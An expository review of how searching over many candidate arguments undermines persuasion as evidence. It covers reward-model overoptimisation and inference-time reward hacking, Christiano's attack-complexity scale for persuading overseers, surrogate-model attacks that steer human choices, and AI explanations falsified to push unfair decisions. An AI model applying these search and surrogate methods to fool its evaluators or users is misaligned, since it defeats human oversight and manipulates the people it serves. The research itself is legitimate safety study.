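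Trick proofs in algebra are an uncontroversial case. Suppose *a* and *b* are equal. Then *a*² = *ab*, and subtracting *b*² from both sides gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling (*a* − *b*) gives *a* + *b* = *b*, so *a* = 0. Since *a* could have been any number, such as 1, this seems to prove that 1 = 0. The mistake is cancelling (*a* − *b*), which is division by zero, but a reader who misses this still knows that 1 is not 0.

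Fantl extends the point to disputed questions, where clever people try to produce convincing arguments, often using methods that a layperson can't evaluate. A layperson should therefore expect to meet arguments that contradict things they know but have no flaw they can find. Such arguments often exist on both sides of a question, and at most one side is right, so many of them have false conclusions. Meeting another one is therefore only weak evidence for its conclusion. Fantl quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who sees a kind of modesty in responding this way, because the reader is doubting their own ability to find the flaw.

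Failing to find a flaw in an argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion if the reader was unlikely to find a flaw even if there was one. Suppose an amateur and an expert are both 95% sure of a claim and find no flaw in an argument against it. If the claim is false, each had a 90% chance of finding no flaw. If it is true, the amateur had a 60% chance of missing the flaw and the expert had a 5% chance. By Bayes' rule, the amateur should now be about 93% sure of the claim and the expert about 51% sure.

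Fantl accepts that a lack of expertise can protect knowledge in this way. But he also holds that someone who knows an argument is misleading should ordinarily be unwilling to become less confident because of it, whereas in this calculation even the amateur becomes slightly less confident.

His argument applies only to readers who already have strong support for their belief. The judges in Barnes and Christiano's debates had no such support for either answer, so an argument they couldn't refute left them little reason to believe or disbelieve its conclusion. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, whose work Fantl discusses, imagines someone who studied an economic question fifteen years ago and now discovers hundreds of later articles and books on it. Ballantyne thinks such a person usually can't rationally keep the old opinion, but Fantl thinks that people who know the evidence only casually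 can often still know they are right.

But if readers should doubt their ability to find flaws in arguments against their beliefs, they should also doubt their ability to find flaws in the arguments that led them to those beliefs. Fantl answers that people may be better at judging the evidence for a belief than the evidence against it. For example, a man who remembers spending an evening at home can trust his memory over a statistical argument that he was somewhere else.

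Laypeople seldom have this advantage on scientific questions. Someone who can't evaluate a statistical argument that vaccines cause autism probably can't evaluate the statistics on the other side either. They are right to reject the argument, but a better reason to reject it is that specialists have examined the evidence and remain unconvinced. Likewise, the amateur in the calculation would have trouble justifying 93% confidence after learning that the expert was now only 51% sure.

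Fantl's advice is for people who know an argument is misleading, but people who only think they know will follow it too. Someone who has accepted an obfuscated argument for a false claim may treat a sound objection as another clever argument whose flaw they can't find. Trouche and colleagues' experiments suggest that people already judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, so many readers will dismiss sound objections this way with little encouragement.

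## How the amount of search changes what a convincing argument shows

The calculation about the amateur and the expert left out how the argument they read was selected. If its author wrote a hundred versions and showed them only the most convincing one, the two readers' failure to find a flaw is much weaker evidence for the conclusion than if the author had written only that version. A simple model shows how much weaker.

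### A model of search for a convincing argument

Suppose an evaluator would accept a typical argument for a true claim with probability *q* and a typical argument for a false claim with probability *p*. A searcher is committed to one claim, which may be true or false. The searcher writes *n* arguments for it, each with an independent chance of success, and shows the evaluator one that the evaluator would accept, if there is one. If the claim is true, at least one argument will work with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If it is false, *p* replaces *q*. By Bayes' rule, being convinced therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

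$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

The table uses *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.01, and an evaluator who starts out undecided.

| Arguments tried | Success if the claim is true | Success if it is false | Ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

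The evaluator is as careful in the last row as in the first, rejecting 99% of arguments for false claims. But a searcher with 1,000 candidates will almost always find one that the evaluator accepts, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from being convinced. The model assumes that the searcher knows which arguments the evaluator would accept, so its figures are upper limits on how often a search through *n* independent candidates could succeed.

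Becoming more careful lowers *p*, but a searcher can offset this by trying more candidates. While *np* is small, the searcher's chance of success with a false claim is close to *np*, so doubling *n* cancels the benefit of halving *p*. With *p* at 0.5% and 20 candidates, the ratio is about 10, the same as with *p* at 1% and ten candidates. Halving a false acceptance rate may take a person years of training, while a searcher with a language model can easily double the number of drafts.

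Evaluators rarely know *n*, and even a slight suspicion of heavy search should matter. If there is a 90% chance that the author wrote only one argument and a 10% chance that they picked from 1,000, the ratio falls from 50 to about 5. Seeing the failed arguments would help. An evaluator who knows that the searcher tried ten arguments, but sees only the successful one, should move 10 to 1 in favour of the claim. If they learn that the other nine would not have convinced them, they should instead move about 9 to 1 against it, because a true claim would usually have produced about five convincing arguments.

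Medical research has the same problem. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (John Ioannidis, 2005) considers several teams studying one question when the public pays attention only to a positive result. Its formula gives the same ratio, with *q* as a study's chance of detecting a real effect and *p* as its chance of a false alarm. If these are 80% and 5%, a positive result from a single study multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16, but at least one positive result from ten teams multiplies them by only 2.5.

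*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007), a reply to Ioannidis, shows that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. For arguments, the equivalent of replication is a second evaluator. If an argument has to convince two people whose mistakes are unrelated, *p* falls from 1% to 0.01% and *q* from 50% to 25%. A search through 100 candidates then gives a ratio of about 100 instead of 1.6.

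Evaluators often make the same mistakes, though. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. The models accepted 51% of the wrong answers on average. At least six of the eight accepted the same wrong answer a third of the time, compared with about 15% if they were equally lenient and their mistakes were unrelated. Adding evaluators helps only where most of them aren't fooled. Replacing one randomly chosen model's verdict with the majority of nine such verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, to 53%, but on a set of difficult science questions the same change cut it by a quarter.

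### When extra candidates gain nothing

The model also assumes that every false claim is equally easy to argue for. Suppose instead that the evaluator would reject every possible argument for 90% of false claims and accept one argument in ten for the rest. The average false acceptance rate is still 1%, and the ratio after one argument is still 50. The ratio falls to 15 with ten candidates and to 10 with a hundred. More searching doesn't lower it further, because for 90% of false claims there is no argument the evaluator would accept.

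Iyengar's data show that this effect can be large when a language model searches for correct answers. On average, one small model solved a mathematics problem in 27% of its attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

With unlimited search, the ratio approaches the share of true claims for which some argument would convince the evaluator, divided by the corresponding share of false claims. A cautious reader may be open to persuasion on many false claims and still reject many true ones, since many true claims have no argument that a layperson would accept. Much of the disagreement over whether people resemble image classifiers is about the second share, which nobody knows for people. For classifiers, the equivalent is the share of pictures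 that an attacker can get mislabeled by making only tiny changes, which is about a quarter for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier and nearly all for ordinary ones.

The candidates may also resemble one another. Ten rewordings of the same argument might all fail for the same reason, in which case they count as little more than one candidate. A searcher who tries different premises and different kinds of evidence is more likely to find a convincing argument in the same number of attempts.

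### Search strength in bits

Choosing one of *n* candidate arguments is a search of log₂ *n* bits, so doubling the number of candidates adds one bit. An evaluator's resistance can be measured on the same scale as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the false acceptance rate. A rate of 1% gives 6.6 bits. While *np* is small and the searcher is almost certain to find a convincing argument if the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is about 1/(*np*), so each bit of search removes one bit of evidence. If the false acceptance rate is 1%, a convincing argument found by a ten-bit search (1,024 candidates) provides almost no evidence for the claim.

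Paul Christiano proposed a similar scale for measuring how hard an attack is to find. By an attack he meant messages that make a well-meaning person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that persuades someone to sabotage a shared project. He imagined a person making up questions by ordinary, harmless methods: thinking of something in their own life, picking a subject at random, splitting off part of a larger question, or occasionally typing random letters. These methods give every possible question *Q* some probability μ(*Q*), and the question's complexity is

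$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

With logarithms to base 2, an attack of 20 bits would turn up about once in a million questions. Christiano wanted to use the measure in a scheme where a group of people answers a hard question by splitting it into parts too simple to contain an attack.

He then guessed how complex an attack would have to be to work on a thoughtful AI researcher who had been told about every known danger. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ randomly generated questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where between these numbers attacks would begin to appear. The two numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits.

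Christiano thought that researchers could test the lower number by brute force. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. At that rate, 100 million questions would take 50 years. But he expected that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random generation, which would cut the time to between three weeks and five years. He would have been surprised if they found an attack that worked on a careful person, and thought that if they did, people could probably be prepared for it.

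If 100 million random questions contained no attack, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than three in 100 million are attacks, which is a resistance of about 25 bits. No test of this kind could show a resistance of 100 bits. Christiano made these guesses before language models could write arguments cheaply. A model can now generate 100 million questions for testers or attackers, but finding out how people respond still requires people to read them.

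Christiano was sure that his definition was not the right one and expected someone to find a better one. One problem is that complexity equals the difficulty of finding an attack only if the searcher tries candidates blindly. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion settings, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. Likewise, a searcher could build a ten-paragraph argument by testing ten versions of each paragraph in turn and keeping the best. If readers' reactions show which version is best each time, 100 trials could produce an argument that blind search would find once in ten billion attempts, a complexity of about 33 bits. People might therefore pass Christiano's test and still be vulnerable to someone who learns from each attempt.

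How often an evaluator accepts incorrect work can also depend on who wrote it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that incorrect programs written by more capable language models are more likely to pass a standard set of tests. Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models. Of the incorrect programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, the lowest-scoring model mentioned, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. The tests were the same for every model, so an evaluator's false acceptance rate against one writer may be a poor guide to its rate against a better one.

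An alternative is to measure how much effort an actual searcher needs. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes training one language model to write convincing wrong solutions and another, the checker, to catch them. Over five rounds of training the checker, attackers needed more steps to find a convincing wrong solution, and larger checkers were harder to fool. This measure allows for attackers who learn from their attempts, but it applies only to the attackers someone has tried.

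### Keeping the highest-scoring answer

So far the searcher has been an advocate, who always argues for the same claim, but many searches let the conclusion vary. For example, a program might generate *n* answers to a question and submit one at random from those that pass a check. If 30% of the answers are right, and the check passes 50% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, then about 96% of the answers that pass are right. This figure doesn't depend on *n*. Iyengar proves that, for a given question, more attempts make it more likely that some answer passes but don't change how often the submitted answer is right.

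Search is much less harmful when the truth can affect which conclusion wins. It can still do harm across many questions, because when the program can't answer a question, extra attempts only produce more wrong answers that might pass. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

What a convincing argument shows changes again if the evaluator scores the answers and the searcher keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n* sampling. The scores often come from a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings and used to score another model's outputs. An early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), generated 100 solutions to each problem and used a trained model to choose among them. With enough training data, this worked much better than generating one solution.

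In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as such a search gets larger. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model.

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers written by a language model, and always preferred the answer it scored higher. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
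2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict these preferences.
3. They had the language model write *n* answers to each request and kept the answer that a proxy scored highest.
4. They looked up the gold model's score for that answer.

The proxy's score kept rising as *n* grew. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which they called overoptimisation. They measured the amount of search by how far selection changes the distribution of answers, a quantity known as the KL divergence, which for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* with natural logarithms. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

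$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (values chosen only for illustration), the gold score is 0.83 for the best of ten answers, 1.00 for the best of about 150, and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened at 60,000, a search of about 16 bits.

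Two kinds of error explain the shape. The first is ordinary noise in the scores. If an answer's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, the top-scoring answer probably has an error in its favor. If quality and error are equally variable and both follow bell curves, a high-scoring answer's quality is, on average, half as far above the mean as its score. The top-scoring answer of 1,000 would score about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its quality would be about 2.3 above. A larger search would still find better answers on average.

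Noise of this kind can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. A proxy cue fails in this way under heavy selection, and a test on ordinary answers would not reveal the failure.

### Later findings on overoptimisation

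Later work has found the same rise and fall with other models and training methods, but has also shown that the fall is not inevitable. In simulations described in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a searcher chose the candidate with the highest sum of quality and error from up to 65,536 candidates. When the errors followed a bell curve, the winner's true quality rose steadily with the amount of search. When extreme errors were very frequent, it never rose noticeably above average, since almost every winner won because of an enormous error. For arguments, the corresponding question is whether a few bad ones are vastly more convincing than their merits justify, or whether most are only slightly overrated.

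Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, identify four possible patterns as *n* grows: true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a proof that quality can change direction at most once, whatever its relation to the score. This seems too general, because quality can change direction twice if the score is reliable for ordinary answers, misleading for good ones and reliable again for the very best. In their experiments with small models, quality rose and then fell, although in some runs selection made answers worse from the start.

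They also built a case in which the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers. By *n* = 50, a more cautious way of choosing already gave results about 10% better than taking the highest-scoring answer, because the best of 50 answers falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time.

More feedback raises the limit slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the improvement available from search is roughly proportional to

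$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the amount of search, measured by the KL divergence. Beyond a certain point, more search is useless without more comparisons, and doubling the comparisons justifies at most about one more doubling of the candidates. In experiments with up to 8,192 answers per request, they increased the comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best improvement they could get followed the square root of log *M* closely, and that quantity grows by only 40% over the whole range. Their comparisons came from a large reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' work, and they leave tests with human preferences for the future.

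Other remedies have helped only partly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but by less each time. Using several reward models together reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). One likely reason is that reward models built from the same underlying language model make related errors, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes. The language models that accepted the same wrong mathematical answers also made related errors.

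Search can also favour the surface features that people associate with sound arguments. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a language model on legal questions, using an automatic score as the reward. The score rose during training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal phrasing. The paper's subtitle describes the failure as "strategic abstention", so the lost accuracy may include questions on which the model avoided committing to an answer. Because the reward was an automatic score, the result doesn't show that lawyers would have been misled by these answers.

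Even when measured accuracy improves, it may overstate how good the arguments are. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking of solutions with checking by hand. Accuracy generally rose with the number of attempts under both methods, but it stayed higher under automatic marking. Larger searches found more good solutions, though bad ones still passed the automatic marking.

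### The missing measurement for careful readers

Nobody seems to have measured *p* for careful readers when someone has searched hard for arguments that will convince them. Gao and colleagues' curves can't show it, because their gold model is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters may prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. They note that their experiment leaves out this error, which is the one an adversarial argument exploits. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

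Trouche and colleagues' first experiment gives rough figures for less careful readers. Participants who failed to recognise their own arguments accepted 34% of those for wrong answers and 59% of those for right ones. With these rates, the model gives a ratio of only 1.7 for one argument and almost exactly 1 for the best of ten. These participants were solving short puzzles and may not have been paying much attention. Someone who reads slowly, checks the sources and asks a specialist should do much better, but it is unclear whether their false acceptance rate would be one in a hundred or one in a billion.

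An ordinary experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. If 1,000 careful readers each reject an argument for a false claim, the experimenters can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 0.3%. If *p* were 0.3%, a searcher would expect to find one argument that works among about 330 independent candidates. A more informative experiment would first search hard for convincing arguments, then show the best ones to new readers with plenty of time and access to the sources. The search would need either a great many readers or a surrogate model that makes the same mistakes they do.

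## What the searcher knows about the people being persuaded

The number of readers a search needs depends partly on what the searcher learns from each one. A lawyer who can ask mock jurors how sure they were and when they began to doubt learns more from one rehearsal than a lawyer who hears only their verdict. Computer security researchers sort attacks on classifiers by what the attacker can observe, and most of these levels of access have a counterpart in persuading people.

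| What the searcher can observe | Classifier | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's full workings | Every parameter, so the searcher can compute a gradient | No counterpart so far; it would take a complete working model of the person's brain |
| Graded responses | The probability that the classifier gives to each label | How strongly the person agrees, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Accept-or-reject responses | Only the label | A vote, a purchase or a verdict |
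| No responses, except from a surrogate model | The responses of another classifier trained on similar pictures | The responses of a mock jury, or of a computer model fitted to other people's answers |

With full access, one calculation shows which way to change every value in a photograph. With graded responses, the searcher has to find this out by trying changes, but each trial shows whether the evaluator has moved closer to accepting, as the clicking dials of the combination lock do for a thief. Accept-or-reject responses hide partial progress. An argument that raises a reader's confidence in a false claim from 10% to 40% gets the same "no" as one that changes nothing.

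People also give graded responses without meaning to, for example by hesitating. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades people better when it receives signals from their bodies. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held and received the measurements in two of the conversations. Before participants knew that the chatbot received their measurements, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without them. Over the whole experiment, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

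The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot interpreted people's reactions correctly. Only the version with the measurements had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and that version also asked fewer questions. A more assertive style might have worked just as well without the measurements.

### Why testing on people is costly

Suppose one version of an argument convinces 50% of readers and another convinces 55%. To tell them apart reliably, the searcher has to show each version to about

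$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

readers, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from two conventional requirements: a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 50% and 55%, *n* is about 1,560. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many readers. Testing 1,000 versions with 1,560 readers each would take 1.56 million responses.

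The searcher needs fewer readers if they rate how strongly they believe the claim, rather than only accepting or rejecting it. If people accept a claim when their strength of belief passes a threshold, and that strength follows a bell curve that ratings measure accurately, the searcher needs about 990 readers per version. If readers also rate their belief before the argument, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the number falls to about 360.

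People are also harder to test repeatedly than classifiers. A searcher can show a classifier a million slightly different versions of a photograph, and the classifier starts every trial in the same state. A person who reads a second version of an argument remembers the first, and may find the claim more believable just because it is familiar. Even asking for an opinion can affect later answers, because people may try to be consistent. Wei, Qu and colleagues always told participants about the sensing halfway through, because participants couldn't unlearn it. They therefore couldn't tell whether the chatbot seemed less persuasive afterwards because participants knew about the sensing or because they were tired of arguing.

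People can't start afresh, so comparing several methods usually requires a new group of people for each. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to design the most effective way to steer people's choices in a simple game. The organisers recruited 3,521 people to test the entries and paired each person with a single entry, according to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*.

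Adaptive testing requires fewer readers because it uses early responses to decide which versions to keep testing. Suppose a searcher has 64 versions of an argument. Showing each to 1,560 readers would take about 100,000 people. Instead, the searcher could show each version to 50 readers, drop the less persuasive half, and repeat with twice as many new readers per version each round. The last round would test two versions on 1,600 new readers each, bringing the total to 19,200 people.

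The saving comes with a risk of dropping a good version early. If one version convinces 55% of readers and the others 50%, the 55% version has about a one-in-four chance of landing in the worse half after the first 50 readers. A searcher who wants a more persuasive argument but doesn't need the best one may accept that risk.

### A surrogate model fitted to people's choices

With a surrogate model, the searcher can avoid most testing on people. Building the model requires data from people, but the searcher can then test as many candidate arguments on it as computing power allows, resetting it to the same state before each test. If the surrogate is a neural network, the searcher also has full access to its workings.

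In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a three-stage method to steer people's choices in three games. They trained with surrogates for people because they considered training directly on people unfeasible, as people respond slowly and the training needs a very large number of trials.

1. They collected records of people playing a game normally and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice from what had happened so far. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had earlier used this approach to model the choices of people with and without depression.
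2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to control the game. It played against the surrogate many times, and the training reinforced whatever made the surrogate behave as they wanted.
3. They let the adversary control the game for new people.

The first game came from Dan and Loewenstein's competition. Players made 100 choices between two squares and saw a smiling face whenever a choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, aiming to make players prefer one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target square more often.

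Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the surrogate to the choices of 484 people. They then compared 162 versions of the adversary in 324,000 simulated games, 2,000 for each version, and tested the best one on 157 people, who chose the target square 70% of the time. Equal rewards might suggest 50%. The adversary tended to assign rewards to the other square when players were unlikely to choose it, so players seldom discovered those rewards.

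In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw one shape and do nothing when they saw another. The first shape appeared in 90% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the player's responses, so it relied entirely on a surrogate fitted to 770 other people. The 139 new players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the increase may seem modest, but point out that the adversary was very limited in what it could do.

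The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units of money and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. The surrogate learned from 232 investors whose trustee had made random repayments.

One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible as the trustee, made high repayments at first and then cut them sharply. With 209 new investors, it earned significantly more than random repayments had. Another, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, reduced the gap between them in games with 155 people. Early generosity is a proxy cue that usually suggests a partner is trustworthy, but a partner who plans to cut repayments later can easily be generous at first.

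The experiments show that a search against a surrogate can find ways to influence people who took no part in the search. But the players responded to rewards, shapes and repayments, and had no argument to evaluate. They also couldn't inspect how the game worked, whereas a reader can check at least some of an argument's claims. Dezfouli called the research theoretical and its implications "potentially quite staggering", according to CSIRO, the Australian science agency where he worked (CSIRO, 2021).

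### Altering the reasons for a recommendation

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied a similar method to something closer to an argument. Their participants made decisions with the help of an AI system, which explained each recommendation with scores showing how much each fact or word had supposedly contributed to it. For example, the scores might suggest that a defendant's previous convictions counted heavily towards a prediction that he would reoffend.

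Li and Yin first collected people's decisions on four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. Each task had 42 to 80 people, who made 15 decisions each. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network on these decisions to predict what a person would decide, given the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The network predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

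They then searched for explanations that would lead the network to a decision they had chosen in advance. In symbols, they looked for

$$\min_{e'} \; L\big(H(x,\, m,\, e'),\, \hat{y}\big),$$

where *x* is the case, *m* the AI's recommendation, *e′* the new explanation and *ŷ* the decision they wanted. *H* is the network's prediction of what a person would decide, and *L* measures how far that prediction is from *ŷ*. This is almost the same calculation as in the panda attack, with an explanation in place of the photograph and a model of a person in place of the image classifier. The new scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall. But the search began with random scores, so the new explanation need not have resembled the AI's real reasons.

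Li and Yin tried to steer people toward unfair decisions. In the task about reoffending, for example, the target was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white defendant. They showed the new explanations to 65 to 92 new participants per task, while others saw explanations from two standard methods. The AI's recommendations were the same for everyone.

In the income and reoffending tasks, the false explanations increased the gap between groups in wrongly positive decisions, such as wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend. In the task about biased texts, they increased the gap in wrongly negative decisions. The evidence for the toxicity task was weaker. Li and Yin measured unfairness in two ways in each of the four tasks and report statistically significant effects in three of the eight comparisons.

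Participants apparently didn't notice anything wrong, since they rated the false explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. The ratings are only indirect evidence, because they don't show how many people had suspicions. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation and couldn't check how the AI had reached its recommendation. Explanations of an AI's reasoning are harder to check than arguments whose premises are about the world.

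The same method could also help people. In another experiment, Li and Yin chose targets by combining people's independent decisions with the AI's recommendations, which usually gives better answers than either alone. The explanations made people more accurate in every task except toxicity, where they already got more than 80% right. These explanations were as artificial as the harmful ones, and people again rated them no differently from the standard ones.

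### Language models as simulated audiences

For arguments in ordinary language, a language model is the obvious surrogate for a human reader. A searcher can prompt one to play a reader and rate how convincing an argument is, or train one on records of how real people responded.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a language model on 56,283 political conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. Another model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing one reply from at least 12 amounts to at least 3.6 bits of search per turn. In conversations with people in Britain, this method increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 percentage points for two openly available models. For the smaller model, the total effect rose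 from about 6 points to 9.

The same method added only 0.63 points on average for leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from. The results show that a surrogate can help select arguments that are more persuasive to real people, but this surrogate learned from tens of thousands of people.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make simulated people more realistic by giving language models equations from psychology and economics. One of these, known as Grether's model, describes how people depart from Bayes' rule:

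$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of the evidence})^{\beta}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. In Bayes' rule, α, the weight on the earlier opinion, and β, the weight on the evidence, are both 1. Suppose a court is 20% sure that a defendant is guilty and hears testimony that is nine times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, the court should become 69% sure. If β is 0.5, the court gives the evidence too little weight and becomes only 43% sure. If α is 0.5 instead, it gives its earlier opinion too little weight and becomes 82% sure.

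Cheng and colleagues tested this on records of 56,623 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They estimated α and β for each court session from its verdicts and gave the values to language models. With these values, the stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% more often than when they only played a character. But the values contain information about the real verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from the equation.

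*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with real ones message by message. Participants discussed a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, with GPT-5 and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. In an analysis of 84 conversations, 44 participants barely changed their minds. The other 40 tended to move a lot early on and then partly return to their original view.

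Moore and colleagues built a simulated person with an explicit set of connected beliefs. For example, someone who comes to believe short videos reduce attention spans should also become more inclined to think social media make people stupid. The program splits each message into claims, adjusts the probabilities of the beliefs those claims concern, then uses a language model to write a reply. Another language model rated how human the conversations seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulation with connected beliefs scored 81, real people scored 80, and a language model simply playing a person scored 65.

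A more direct test gave weaker results. Moore and colleagues started the simulations from real participants' beliefs and compared the outcomes with those of similar participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the simulation with connected beliefs and 0.145 for the ordinary language model. They treat this difference as only a preliminary sign. How human a surrogate seems to a language model is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it predicts what people will believe.

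### Arguments that work only on the surrogate

A search may find arguments that persuade a surrogate but not the people it represents. Moore and colleagues tested this with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The ordinary language models playing people changed their beliefs more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. One simulated person began with about 3% belief that governments should be allowed to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments hardly changed that belief, but the repetitive persuader raised it to 92%.

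The repetitive persuader was ranked against five leading language models by how far each moved the simulated person in the intended direction. It came second when the audience was an ordinary language model, first when that model also had a description of the connected beliefs, and last with the full simulation. A searcher who relied on either of the first two audiences might therefore choose bare repetition over a real argument. The participants talked only to GPT-5, so Moore and colleagues did not directly measure how repetition would have affected them. The illusory truth effect suggests that it would have some influence, but far less than a rise from 3% to 92%.

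Dezfouli and colleagues found a similar problem with the game of two squares. They also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each option is. That adversary made Q-learning programs choose the target square 73.4% of the time, but it managed only 58.1% against the surrogate fitted to people. The adversary trained on the human surrogate reached 76.4% against that surrogate and only 55.2% against Q-learning. A searcher who assumed that people learn by Q-learning would have missed most of the available effect.

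Even the matched surrogate somewhat overestimated how often real players would choose the target, predicting 76.4% when the actual rate was 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the original data. Choosing the best of 162 versions by their simulated results would also tend to favor one that exploited the surrogate's errors. A search can also lead the surrogate into situations unlike any in its training data, as Gao and colleagues suggested for reward models. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem and proposed retraining the surrogate on people's responses whenever a search fails.

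An imperfect surrogate can still help the searcher. Suppose the persuasiveness of the candidate arguments follows a bell curve, and the surrogate's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the arguments' real effect on people. The surrogate's top-scoring argument out of 1,000 would be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than average, or about as persuasive as the best of 12 arguments chosen with perfect knowledge of people's reactions. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be less persuasive than the best of three chosen with perfect knowledge. The calculation assumes that the correlation holds even for extreme scores, which Gao and colleagues' results on overoptimisation give reason to doubt.

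Searching against several different surrogates at once, as Elsayed and colleagues did with image classifiers, may also help with arguments. Cheng and colleagues trained small language models to persuade simulated people who followed various rules for changing their beliefs. These models changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against audiences that followed Bayes' rule, including when the audience was another language model, GPT-5-mini. The effect on people could be smaller.

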